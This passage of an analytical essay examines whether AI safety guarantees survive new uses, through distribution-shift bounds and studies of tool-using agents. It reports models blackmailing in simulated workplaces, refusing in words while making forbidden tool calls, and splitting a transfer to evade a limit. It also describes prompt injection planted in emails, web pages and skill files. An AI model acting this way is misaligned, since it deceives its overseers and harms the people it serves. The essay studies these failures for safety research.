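The premise that nobody can specify all new uses beforehand is plausible if "specify" means "list". Kauffman makes the same point about the uses of a screwdriver. But people can also specify uses by a property they share. "Every payment that the assistant makes without human approval" covers refunds as well as payments for purposes that nobody has thought of. *AGI Ruin* is compatible with this, because it allows that developers might forecast a superset of the later problems, and a superset can contain many members that nobody can name.

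A description is useful only if someone can check whether a use fits it. Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example shows how such a check can fail. "Emails that assist a fraud" is a clear enough category, but a model that sees only the text of the email cannot apply it. A mail scanner that compares the link with a list of known malicious sites has a better chance. Payments are easier to check because they all have to pass through a payment service, which can record the amount and recipient whatever the payment is for.

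A description also defines which uses a claim covers without providing a failure rate for them. Suppose the retailer wants to claim that 99.9% of the assistant's payments go to the right person. Testers can try refunds, discounts and any other payments they think of, but the description also covers payments they did not think of. Those might go wrong much more often, and the tests provide no evidence about them. The retailer can claim that no unapproved payment will exceed $100 without estimating a rate, because the claim holds for every kind of payment if the payment service rejects any larger unapproved payment.

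A rule can reduce a harm that its writers have no concept of. The early industrialists had no idea of a global greenhouse effect, but they could have written a rule limiting the total amount of gas leaving a chimney, and it would have reduced the harm. However, they had no reason to choose that rule over thousands of others. People who write guarantees today have a similar problem. They can limit broad categories of action, such as payments or messages to strangers, without knowing what those limits will prevent, but they may leave out the category that turns out to matter.

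### How much gradual progress helps

Foresight would also be easier if AI improved in small steps. Shah and colleagues make this one of the main assumptions of DeepMind's plan. They call it approximate continuity, meaning that general capabilities improve fairly smoothly and predictably as developers add computing power, data and research effort. If this is true, developers can extrapolate from current trends, prepare for the capabilities likely to come next rather than for arbitrarily powerful systems, and correct their mistakes as they go.

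There is fairly good evidence that average performance across many tasks can be predicted. Shah and colleagues cite research that predicted scores on large collections of tasks after a tenfold increase in computing power, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Another study used models trained with a twentieth of the computing power to predict average performance across 17 tasks to within one percentage point. Single tasks are harder to predict, but Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which one model was guessing and the next was over 90% accurate. In the two cases they describe, the newer model used about ten times as much computing power as its predecessor, or more.

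Some apparent jumps in capability come from how researchers measure it. Suppose an agent has to complete 20 steps without a mistake. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes the task 12% of the time (0.9^20). At 95% per step it completes the task 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82%. Success at the whole task goes from rare to usual, but a researcher who measures single steps will see only gradual improvement.

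Users, however, care about the whole task. A company will not hand over its invoices to an agent that gets one batch in eight right, but it may if the agent gets four in five right. Shah and colleagues write that the measures that matter in practice are often the ones that jump, and that researchers may find the smoother measure only after the jump. Capability can therefore improve smoothly while new uses appear suddenly, and a forecast of average scores does not show which uses will appear.

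Continuous progress can also be fast. Shah and colleagues define continuity relative to computing power, data and research effort, and they think AI may soon accelerate the research itself. A trend that looks gentle when plotted against research effort could then take very little calendar time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a related point with a simple model, in which the gap G between the capability of AI and that of the people controlling it grows whenever AI's capability increases faster than theirs, however smoothly both increase. The paper adds that a growing gap may still be small. Likewise, if five important new types of use appear each month and testers can examine only three, 24 will be waiting after a year, without any sudden jump.

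DeepMind's plan also does not assume that developers will notice everything. It still requires foresight, but it values gradual release partly because users are likely to find capabilities that the company has missed. This is a reasonable way to discover uses, but a guarantee issued on the release date cannot rely on discoveries made afterwards. The plan can tolerate some surprises, provided that they are not too large, too frequent or too general. Continuity therefore supports a regularly revised plan much more than it supports a fixed list of uses.

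### What a guarantee can cover without a list

A guarantee can cover uses it doesn't list, so the premise that it covers only the uses it specifies is false if "specify" means "list". The retailer's random sample gave a bound that included unseen types of question, but only while the source of the questions stayed the same. Other claims don't need that condition. The $100 limit applies to all payments, and some mathematical guarantees make no assumption about how uses are distributed.

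Plaut and his colleagues proved a guarantee that relies on similarity. They studied an agent that can ask a human mentor for help and may face situations in which a mistake is irreparable. Regret is how far the agent's expected total reward falls short of the mentor's. With a suitable method, both regret and the number of requests for help grow more slowly than the number of steps T, so the average of each per step approaches zero. If regret equaled the square root of T, for instance, the average loss per step would be 0.1 units of reward after 100 steps and 0.01 after 10,000.

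This theorem does not require a list of situations in advance. It assumes that what the agent learned in one situation carries over to similar ones, and that the agent can calculate exactly how similar two situations are. Plaut says that exact calculation is unrealistic. The theorem also requires a mentor, and it describes a long-run average, so it does not bound the chance of a particular disaster in the first month.

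An experiment Plaut describes shows how hard it can be for an agent to notice that a situation is new. Researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it has to reach a coin. In training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, a very small change by ordinary standards, the agent pursued the wrong goal and ran past the coin to the right-hand wall. The researchers then tried several methods for deciding when the agent should ask for help. Some of the more sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking at random.

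The four-premise argument depends on using "specify" in two senses, because its third and fourth premises are not both clearly true in either one. If specifying means listing, the third premise is true, since nobody can list all future uses, but the fourth is false, since guarantees can cover uses that they do not list. If a general description also counts as specifying, the fourth premise becomes true but the third becomes doubtful, since "every payment without human approval" already describes payments that nobody has imagined.

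A defender could repair the argument by saying that a guarantee covers a use only if somebody has evidence about how the system will behave in it, and that nobody can have tested uses that do not exist yet. This better argument succeeds against any guarantee that rests solely on tests of past uses, but it does not rule out other kinds of evidence. The retailer can inspect the payment service and confirm that it rejects large payments. The retailer can also assume that similar requests will produce similar behaviour, and check this assumption each time a new kind of request arrives.

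Even the repaired argument shows only that some uses fall outside a guarantee. If these make up 5% of next year's uses, the guarantee still covers the other 95%. As with the catch-all category, the new uses could raise the failure rate by as much as five percentage points, unless something else limits their failures.

The weak conclusion from this argument is that no fixed list of uses is enough, and the evidence for it is good. Usage changed substantially within months on OpenRouter and in Claude Code, and OpenClaw shows that outsiders can add affordances without a developer's involvement. The strong conclusion is that no advance guarantee of any kind is possible. Defending it would require showing that no enforced limit or assumption about similarity is reliable for new uses.

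Plaut does not hold the strong view, since he tries to prove guarantees for situations that nobody has foreseen. Narayanan and Kapoor want defences mainly outside the model, where they can work without anyone anticipating each misuse. Yudkowsky comes closest to the strong conclusion, but for systems intelligent enough to plan around their testers. He compares testing such a system to asking someone for five-dollar bills the day before they are due to give you a billion dollars, in a deal that would let a con man steal ten billion from you instead. You learn nothing, because an altruist and a con man would both hand over the bills. With such a system, the similarity of a new use to old ones is poor evidence that the new use is safe. A payment limit does not depend on the system's honesty, but it would fail if the system found another way to move money.

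## How much a bound loses when uses change

A bound can survive a change in uses, but it usually gets weaker. Suppose the retailer's bound of 0.1%, from 3,000 clean tests, still holds for the old kinds of question, and refunds grow to 2% of the traffic. If the assistant fails on a share r of refunds, its total failure rate is at most

0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × r = 0.098% + 0.02 × r

If every refund goes to the wrong account, r is 100% and the total is about 2.1%, or 21 times the old bound. To keep the total under 0.2%, r has to stay below about 5%.

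Nothing in the old data limits r. Two assistants could answer questions identically even though one would pay every refund correctly and the other would get every refund wrong. Neither could issue refunds during the April test, so both would have produced the same 3,000 clean replies. A method that calculates a limit on r from those replies alone must give both assistants the same limit, and the only limit true of both is 100%, however many more questions they had answered before the launch.

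Testing a few actual refunds helps much more. If the assistant handles 58 randomly drawn refunds without a failure, the retailer can be 95% confident that r is at most about 5%. Each of the two bounds has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the retailer can be only 90% confident that the total is under 0.2%. If refunds are 2% of traffic, it takes about 2,900 sessions to collect 58 of them, and customers bear any failures in the meantime.

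### Measuring the change

The total-variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one group of uses. The uses on which the system fails are one such group, so

later failure rate ≤ old failure rate + total-variation distance

In the refund example the distance is 2%, and the bound is again 2.1%. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) proves the same kind of result for conformal prediction, a method that gives a set of possible answers meant to include the right one at a stated rate. The guaranteed rate falls by at most the total-variation distance.

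This bound assumes the worst case, in which all the added traffic fails. Results are often better. *C-GRPO* (2026) calibrated a language model's guarantee on school mathematics problems and tested it on other material, including very difficult science questions. The model did much better than the bound required. *CARE* (2026), which describes a safety layer for medical summaries, moved its settings from one set of records to another, where its formal guarantee no longer applied. The error rate stayed within the 15% limit in 19 of 20 transfers and reached 15.5% in the other. However, the settings had kept errors well below the limit on the original records, and *CARE* says this margin absorbed much of the shift.

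*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) points out that the inequality is true even if nobody knows the distance, but that a numerical certificate needs a justified upper limit on it. A small sample from deployment does not provide that limit when the documents can be of any kind, because almost every document is unique and two samples share hardly any items whether or not they come from the same source. The retailer can count refund questions, but that count misses changes among the other questions.

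The density ratio, which compares how common each use is before and after the change, gives another bound. If no use becomes more than five times as common, the failing uses together become at most five times as common, so a failure rate of at most 0.1% before the change is at most 0.5% after it.

Which bound is better depends on how uses change. At least 17 in every 100 Claude Code sessions changed category between October 2025 and April 2026, so the total-variation bound would rise from 0.1% to at least 17.1%. Among the categories described earlier, the largest increase was a doubling. If that was the largest increase in any category, and the mix within each category stayed the same, the density-ratio bound would be 0.2%. Total variation is better for the customs questions, which went from one in 10,000 to one in 20. It gives a bound of about 5.1%, while the density ratio is 500 and gives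 a useless bound of 50%.

A single new use makes the density ratio infinite. Refunds, for example, went from zero to 2% of traffic, and no multiple of zero is 2%. The two bounds can be combined by applying the density ratio only to old uses and counting every new use as a failure. If old uses become at most five times as common and new uses make up 2% of traffic, the failure rate is at most 5 × 0.1% + 2%, or 2.5%.

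Testers who know the ratios can also re-weight old results so that each test counts in proportion to how common its kind of use has become. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on software that decides whether an AI system's output is reliable enough to use. When requests outside the system's scope rose to 30% of traffic, the share of accepted outputs that were correct fell to 75.3%. Re-weighting with the exact ratios restored it to 93.5%, but the software then accepted only 45.5% of requests.

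Re-weighting can only change how much existing tests count, and no April test involved a refund. The ratios may also be unknown. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) deals with electricity grids whose controller affects the conditions it later handles. The paper therefore tests a fresh sample from the running grid instead of estimating the ratios.

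### Guarantees over a set of distributions

A guarantee can also cover every distribution in a stated set around P, called an ambiguity set. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) builds prediction sets that keep almost exactly the promised accuracy for all distributions whose divergence from P is within a chosen limit. The method still has to estimate how large the future shift will be.

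The distance measure determines which kinds of novelty the set of distributions includes. Kullback-Leibler divergence, a common measure, is infinite if a later distribution gives weight to something that had none before. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) explains that a set based on this divergence therefore excludes all such distributions.

The Wasserstein or earth mover's distance between two probability distributions is the least work needed to reshape one into the other, as if each were a pile of earth, where work is the amount moved times how far it moves. A bound can be stated over the set of all distributions within a given distance, called the radius, of the observed one. If the radius is positive, then for any outcome the set includes a distribution that gives it some probability, according to *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization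 with zero-one uncertainties* (2020). *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) notes that a radius of zero leaves only the observed distribution, while a large enough radius allows all the probability to fall on any single scenario.

| Set of later distributions | A known use becomes more common | New content | New affordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio at most 5 | Up to five times | Excluded | Excluded |
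| Limited Kullback-Leibler divergence | Included, up to a limit | Excluded | Excluded |
| Total variation at most 2% | Up to 2% of traffic | Up to 2% of traffic | Up to 2% of traffic, even if nobody can name it |
| Limited earth mover's distance | Included, up to a limit | Included, with more room for content like the old | Included once someone defines its distance from old uses |
| Every distribution on a list of uses | Included | Included if on the list | Included if on the list |

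The earth mover's distance can bound the failure rate only if failure changes gradually with distance. Suppose refunds lie one unit away from the old questions, and moving one unit raises the failure probability by at most five percentage points. If 2% of the traffic moves one unit, the overall failure rate rises by at most 0.1 percentage points, to 0.2%. Assuming that r is below 5% gives about the same result. The distance method replaces that assumption with one about similarity, and someone still has to justify both the one-unit distance and the five-point limit.

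The last row of the table is equivalent to a worst-case claim. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) notes that protecting against every distribution on a given set of outcomes is the same as protecting against the worst single outcome. It also describes sets of distributions defined by an average, which can be more useful. If the payment service enforces a budget averaging $10 per payment, at most 1% of payments can reach $1,000, because 1,000 payments would share $10,000, enough for only ten that large. Like the $100 limit, this bound holds whatever the payments are for.

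### What has to link old and new uses

Machine-learning researchers have studied a similar problem, in which a program learns from one source of data and then has to work on another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, use the example of a spam filter trained on current users' email and then given to a new user. Leaving out a term for sampling error, their main result is

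error on new data ≤ error on old data + ½ × divergence + λ

The divergence here is less demanding than total variation because it measures only differences in groups of emails on which two filters of the type being trained could disagree. Researchers can estimate it without knowing which emails are spam, by training a program to tell the old users' email from the new user's, with more errors indicating a smaller divergence.

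The remaining term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single filter can achieve on both sources. If the new user wants newsletters that everyone else considers spam, there may be no filter that suits both, in which case λ is large. Calculating λ requires correct answers for the new email as well as the old, so anyone without those answers has to assume that λ is small.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, show that such assumptions are unavoidable. One of their examples uses closely spaced points on a line. The old data are the odd-numbered points, whose correct label is always 0, and the new data are the even-numbered points, whose correct label is always 1. Each available rule splits the line at one place and labels every point to the left 1 and every point to the right 0. Any stretch of the line contains nearly the same share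 of the old points as of the new ones, so the divergence is tiny. Yet a rule that labels every old point correctly can be wrong on nearly all the new ones.

The example also satisfies covariate shift, the popular assumption that the correct answer for any given input never changes. The assumption holds here only because no point appears in both sets, so it provides no information about the new points. Likewise, for the refunds, assuming that the right response to each request is the same as before doesn't help determine the right response to requests that nobody could make before.

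Ben-David, Luu and colleagues prove that covariate shift combined with either a small divergence or a small λ is not enough to guarantee a low error rate on the new data. This holds for any learning method and any number of unlabelled new examples (ones without their correct answers). The proof uses two possible worlds that agree on all the old data and give opposite answers for the new data. The method receives the same examples in both, so its error rates on the new data add up to 100%, and in at least one world it is wrong at least half the time. A small divergence and a small λ together are sufficient, and assuming covariate shift as well adds nothing.

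These theorems concern training a classifier, while the retailer wants to certify a finished assistant, but the same argument applies as for the two assistants with identical April replies. From a million refund requests, the retailer could learn how often customers want refunds and how they phrase them. It could estimate r only after the assistant had processed some of those requests and somebody had checked where the money went.

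A tiny number of refunds in the old data would hardly help. Ben-David and colleagues note that their examples still work if every point with zero weight in the old data is given a very small weight instead. If one old use in a million had been a refund, the density ratio would be finite, at 20,000, but 20,000 times 0.1% is 2,000%, far more than 100%.

Extending a guarantee to refunds before anyone has tested them therefore requires a reason to believe that an assistant that answers questions safely will also handle payments safely. Experiments on tool use can test this.

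### When the meaning of failure changes

The definition of failure can also change, even if customers ask exactly the same questions. For example, a new privacy rule might make it a failure to reveal another customer's name, not just their address. If 1% of the replies that used to pass reveal a name, the failure rate rises to as much as 1.1%, even though the total-variation distance is zero. The bound therefore needs an extra term for the share of uses whose verdict changes. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues include a similar term in a simpler version of their result, but expect it to be small.

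The retailer can recover from this more easily than from a new use. Staff can reread the 3,000 saved replies and count the names. This works as long as the records contain whatever the new definition depends on. They would not if, for example, the definition depended on how a customer later used the information.

Re-weighting cannot correct for such a change, because there is no change in the inputs to measure. It can also increase the error. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues describe two tasks in which the learner receives the same data. Re-weighting reduces the error on new data from 100% to almost zero in the first task, but raises it from zero to almost 100% in the second, where the correct answers for part of the data have been reversed.

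Monitoring is slow to detect this kind of change. In experiments by Priye and colleagues, 2,000 checks detected a shift of 2.5% only 11.3% of the time. At a shift of 5%, recalibrating with newly labelled examples restored the accuracy of accepted outputs to 91.3%, but the software then accepted only about half as many requests. At 10%, recalibration made it reject everything.

New tools can add uses and also change which failures are serious. Syed and colleagues observe that people can usually check and correct a chatbot's false statement, but an agent may turn the same error into an action that is hard to reverse. If the assistant tells a customer they are owed $80 instead of $8, staff can correct the amount before the retailer pays. Once the assistant controls payments, the same mistake costs the retailer $72. The retailer could search old replies for wrong amounts, but customers may ask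 different questions once the assistant can pay them.

### When a system changes its own uses

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study models that influence the data they later receive. In one of their examples, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the distribution that results from using a model with settings θ. A model θ* is a stable point if it is the best model for the distribution it creates:

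θ* minimises the expected loss of θ over data drawn from D(θ*)

Retraining a stable model on the data it produces would give the same model again. It may not be the best model overall, because a different model might do better on the data that it would produce. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares stable models to echo chambers, because the data they produce never contradict them.

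Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a unique stable point if

ε < γ / β

Here ε is the most that the distribution can move, in earth mover's distance, per unit of change in the model. The loss must curve upwards at a rate of at least γ as the model moves away from its best settings, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes with the model or the data. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is one half, ten rounds reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of what it was.

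Without such a condition, retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half and 1 whenever it predicts less, so retraining switches between 0 and 1 forever. A traffic forecast can work this way if drivers avoid a road when it is forecast to be busy and crowd onto it when it is forecast to be clear. Hardt (2026) shows in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that retraining can converge even when a model strongly influences outcomes, provided that the outcomes partly depend on something outside the model, such as the quality of a video, and that a suitable penalty restrains each update.

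A developer who re-issues a guarantee after every release has a similar problem. Tests on the old release's traffic cover only the uses people had for that release, and the new release may attract others. If a model changes by x, and each unit of change moves the distribution of uses by at most L in total variation, the guarantee loses at most L × x. With L at 0.5, a change of 0.01 can add up to half a percentage point, which is five times the retailer's original bound. The developer would therefore need a trustworthy limit on L, small steps between releases and a fresh sample of uses once each release is fixed.

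Mahrous and Di Pietro calculate that a guarantee at a stable point needs about four times as much data at L = 0.5 as it would without feedback, and about 100 times as much at L = 0.9. They prove that at L = 1 or above, no method can guarantee the promised accuracy in every such environment without sometimes giving prediction sets that include every possible answer.

*Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cautious way to loosen a system's limits. The method starts from a setting that causes no loss and moves in small steps, each based on data from the current setting. At each step, the measured loss plus allowances for sampling error and for the system's effect on its own data must stay within the target.

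The retailer could start by requiring staff to approve every payment, and then let the assistant make small payments alone. Suppose the target is a failure rate of at most 0.2%, and current data suggest a rate of 0.05% if the limit rises by $10, with another 0.05% for sampling error. If each extra dollar could add 0.01 percentage points by attracting different requests, the $10 increase uses up the remaining 0.1%. The method works only if the allowance for different requests is large enough, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the true sensitivity to such changes is typically unknown.

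This analogy fails for new uses in several ways. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model produces the same distribution whenever it is deployed. But an unchanged model can gain new uses, as happened with OpenClaw. Then x is zero but the distribution still changes, so no finite L describes the change.

A small change in a model can also cause a large change in its uses, as when an agent becomes just reliable enough for people to hand it a whole task. Hardt allows deployment to change how common each kind of input is by any amount, but assumes that it neither adds nor removes kinds of input, which excludes refunds. He also notes that if conditions keep changing arbitrarily, there may be no single stable point.

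A stable point could still be a bad outcome. If the assistant mishandles refunds until customers stop asking for them, its traffic will stabilize and its measured failure rate will fall.

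## Whether safe behaviour in chat carries over to tool use

Developers of language models faced the retailer's problem when their chat models gained tools, and this is the best-documented case of a new kind of use. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all of the training Anthropic used to make its Claude 4 models harmless consisted of conversations without tool calls. That training had been enough while people mostly used the models for chat, but it was not enough for agents. Claude 4 models were among those that resorted to blackmail in simulated workplaces.

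Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the misbehaviour: the safety training accidentally rewarded it, it was a side effect of training for other skills, or the safety training left a gap. They think the gap was largely responsible, because better safety data reduced the misbehaviour and further training reduced it again. But that further training consisted of harmlessness exercises, so its effect is weak evidence against a side effect of training for coding or other skills.

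One hypothesis is that in situations its safety training did not cover, a model relies on what it learned from its original training text, which includes science fiction about dangerous machines. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six leading models in February 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Each model worked in six settings, such as a pharmaceutical company or a school, with four or five mock tools. Most requests were attempts to make the model do something forbidden, such as retrieve patients' records. The operator's standing instructions were neutral, stressed safety or encouraged tool use. In each of 17,420 runs, a program checked for forbidden tool calls and, separately, for a refusal in the model's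 final message.

Even when the instructions stressed safety, 219 runs contained both a refusal and a forbidden call, about 5% of the runs with those instructions and forbidden requests. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs but also made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 made a forbidden call in 7% of the runs where it refused.

The 79% needs careful interpretation, because those instructions told the model to call the relevant tools before it responded. In four of the six settings, any call to a tool that reads data counted as forbidden, even if the model then refused to pass on what it found. Cartagena and Teixeira reply that the query itself is the violation, since it has already reached the database. This standard is reasonable for patients' records and even clearer for payments, because a later refusal does not reverse them.

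*Mind the GAP* shows that a written refusal is poor evidence that an agent did nothing. Its models had tools in every run, so it doesn't show how they would have behaved without them. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compares behaviour with and without tools, using 2,304 prompts in sets of three: one for plain chat, one for a model with tools, and one with tools and more pressure to comply. Half of the sets were harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education or law. A tool call counted as unsafe if it broke one of 20 fixed rules, for example by asking for protected health data or entering "skip_approval" where a form required an approval number.

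The study tested five open models, which anyone can download. The table gives results for ordinary prompts with tools. The last column is calculated from the other three.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls, all harmful requests | Unsafe calls, requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls, other harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 35% | 29% | 41% |
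| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 29% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 17% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% | 14% |

Refusals in chat carried over only partly to tool use. All five models made unsafe calls on some requests they had refused in chat, but less often than on requests they had not refused. Llama was about half as likely to make an unsafe call if it had refused the request in chat. For Qwen and Command R, the difference is small enough that it could be chance.

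Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models by comparing each model's internal activity on harmful and harmless chat prompts. This gave them a signal associated with refusal. In four of the five models, the signal was weaker when tools were available, and in every model a weaker signal made an unsafe call more likely. Restoring the signal to its chat level eliminated between 13% and 34% of unsafe calls in four models, and 90% in Gemma. In most of these cases the model made no call at all, rather than a safer one. Whatever makes these models refuse in chat therefore seems to have some influence on whether they call a tool, but little on how safely they use it.

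An important weakness of the design is that the wording of the prompts changes along with the tools. The chat prompts never mention tools, while the tool prompts ask for specific ones by name. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot attribute the remaining failures to the tools alone. A cleaner test would send the model the same prompts with and without the tools connected.

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave two open models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, the same wording with and without tools. The setting was a simulated bank whose rules prohibited transfers above $1,000 and attempts to split larger ones. In their example, the request was to move $2,000 as an internal correction. Without tools, the model replied that the amount was over the limit. With a transfer tool, the agent said it would make two separate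 transactions and sent $1,000 twice. Depending on how the request was framed, Llama broke the rules in 12% to 85% of runs with tools, and Mistral in 0% to 76%.

However, neither model could break the transfer rule without a transfer tool, so the text-only rate had to be zero. A fairer comparison is between rule-breaking advice in text and rule-breaking actions with tools. Llama never gave such advice, so its change is still large. Mistral did, although the paper's abstract says that both models complied perfectly in text. When a request involved arithmetic, Mistral gave rule-breaking advice in 18% of text-only runs and broke the rules in 57% of runs with tools. When the request was an emergency, both rates were 18%.

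The split payment also shows a weakness in the retailer's limit of $100 per payment, since an assistant could pay out $500 in five parts without exceeding it. The limit would still support the claim that no single payment is above $100, but a claim about how much money can be paid out wrongly needs a limit on the total.

Both studies that compare chat with tool use rely on small or older models, so their rates are a poor guide to current models' rates. The six models in *Mind the GAP* were much stronger and still made forbidden tool calls.

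### Agents that look safe because they rarely act

With neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of Cartagena and Teixeira's runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models. But Claude used no tools in 74% of its runs. In runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls just 11% to 24% of the time. Similarly, in tests by Gupta and colleagues, Command R made few unsafe calls because it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

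Doing nothing is often the right response to a harmful request, so Claude's 80% is an achievement, but it is less useful for predicting what happens when the instructions change. Suppose an agent acts on 10% of risky requests and does something unsafe in 80% of those cases, for a failure rate of 8%. If a new instruction makes it act on half of risky requests, and it is no more careful when it does, the failure rate rises to 40%. In *Mind the GAP*, GPT-5.2's share of runs without a forbidden call ranged from 16% to 73% depending only on the instructions, and Claude's ranged from 74% to 95%.

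A model can also cause harm without using its tools. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven small open models a harmful request, a web address and a tool that could fetch the page. Mistral-7B fetched the page for 8% of the requests. For most of the rest, it gave a harmful answer from what it already knew, which brought its total to 67%. A definition of failure that counted only answers after a tool call would have missed nearly all of the harmful answers.

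The results also include some evidence that safe behaviour carries over to tool use. When asked only to summarise the same page, the seven models fetched it 95% to 100% of the time. Three commercial models fetched the page for 93% to 99% of harmless requests but for only 21% to 44% of harmful ones, so the purpose of a request does affect whether these models use a tool. The small models were less consistent, and 33.6% of their calls on harmful requests came with a written refusal.

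### Instructions that arrive through tools

In the cases so far, the harmful request has come from the user. An agent with tools also reads emails, files and web pages, and an attacker can plant instructions in them. Wei and colleagues tested this with 120 cases, using OpenClaw and two other harnesses. They hid the instructions in a web page, in an email from a trusted sender, or in a skill file, which tells the agent how to carry out a type of task. In OpenClaw, attacks succeeded in 40% of cases against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75% against GPT-5.1, and the rates for three other models were in between.

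These rates do not estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use, because Wei and colleagues refined the attacks against leading models. Their comparison of harnesses is more relevant to a guarantee. The overall success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 40.0% in OpenClaw and 48.6% in Nanobot, a lighter harness, though chance might explain part of the difference. Skill files were the most effective route in OpenClaw (55%, against 45% for email), but email was the most effective in Nanobot (62.5%, against 50% for skill files). Testers who used the OpenClaw results to prioritise defences would therefore have focused on the wrong route for Nanobot.

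Some of the model's caution did carry over. In OpenClaw, no attack got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to forward passwords or other credentials, or to take a destructive action, regardless of how the instructions reached it. GPT-5.1 did each of these in at least 60% of the relevant cases. A model can evidently keep some limits when it gains tools, but its chat replies do not show which ones.

### Training without tools can still help

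The strongest evidence for carry-over comes from training experiments. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 further on various sets of examples, then measured how often it misbehaved in three simulated workplaces that each offered an unethical way to reach a goal. Before this training, it misbehaved 22% of the time.

The researchers first trained the assistant on about 10,000 near-copies of the test situations, in all of which it declined the unethical option. This reduced the rate of unethical choices only to 15%. Next, they generated new responses with extra instructions that encouraged the model to reason about its values, and removed those instructions before training. In these responses the assistant still declined, but it also gave good reasons, and training on them lowered the rate to about 3%. With nearly three times as much text (85 million tokens), the rate fell to about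 1%.

In another set of training chats, the user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, without tools. Training on three million tokens of these chats worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of near-copies. The model trained on the advice chats also did better on a broader automated audit, which matters more for new uses.

The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. As the last step in preparing the chats, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate was 19%. This complicates the idea that Claude 4's problem came from a lack of tool use in training, because the right conversations could apparently have fixed much of it.

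Kutasov and colleagues added tool definitions and more varied standing instructions to the harmful chat requests in the training data, leaving the requests themselves unchanged. The model had no use for the tools, but it then improved faster on the workplace tests, a difference they call small but significant. Because they changed the tools and the instructions together, the separate effect of the tools is unknown.

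Nawal and colleagues found a similar effect in some small models. They trained each of seven models on 80 written refusals and 80 harmless exchanges, none of which involved tools. In three models, this cut tool calls on harmful requests by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points, while the models still made at least 95% of the harmless calls. The other four did not clearly show this pattern. Two of them, for example, stopped using the tool even for harmless requests. The researchers trained each model only once, so the differences between models may not recur if the training is repeated.

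These successes may not generalise. Kutasov and colleagues tried many sets of examples and judged them partly by the same three workplaces, so the best result probably looks better than it would on fresh tests. The broader audit is a partial check. Kutasov and colleagues also report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on near-copies of the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in it but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Training on near-copies can thus make a test less informative, because it improves the score more than the behaviour.

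Evidence on a related method is mixed. Kutasov and colleagues reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% by training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) trained a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems that make good choices. The model did better on multiple-choice questions close to those documents, but on tests of agents its average score did not differ significantly from that of a model trained on documents about AI systems behaving badly. OpenAI's documents differed from Anthropic's, and its model had no other safety training, so the two results do not directly conflict.

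Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developer intends, "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement from December 2026 rather than the result of one experiment. It is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, because a few training methods can carry over well even if most do not.

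Even when training on chats improves a model's behaviour with tools, chat tests are not a good substitute for tests with tools. Training on the advice chats made Claude Sonnet 4 behave better as an agent, but Kutasov and colleagues knew this only because they tested it as an agent.

### What would turn carry-over into a bound

To use its chat results to limit failures with tools, the retailer would need a reliable numerical link between the two failure rates. Suppose it knew that the failure rate on refunds, r, was never more than twice the failure rate on questions. The bound of 0.1% on questions would then limit r to 0.2%. With refunds at 2% of traffic, the overall bound would stay at about 0.1% instead of rising to 2.1%.

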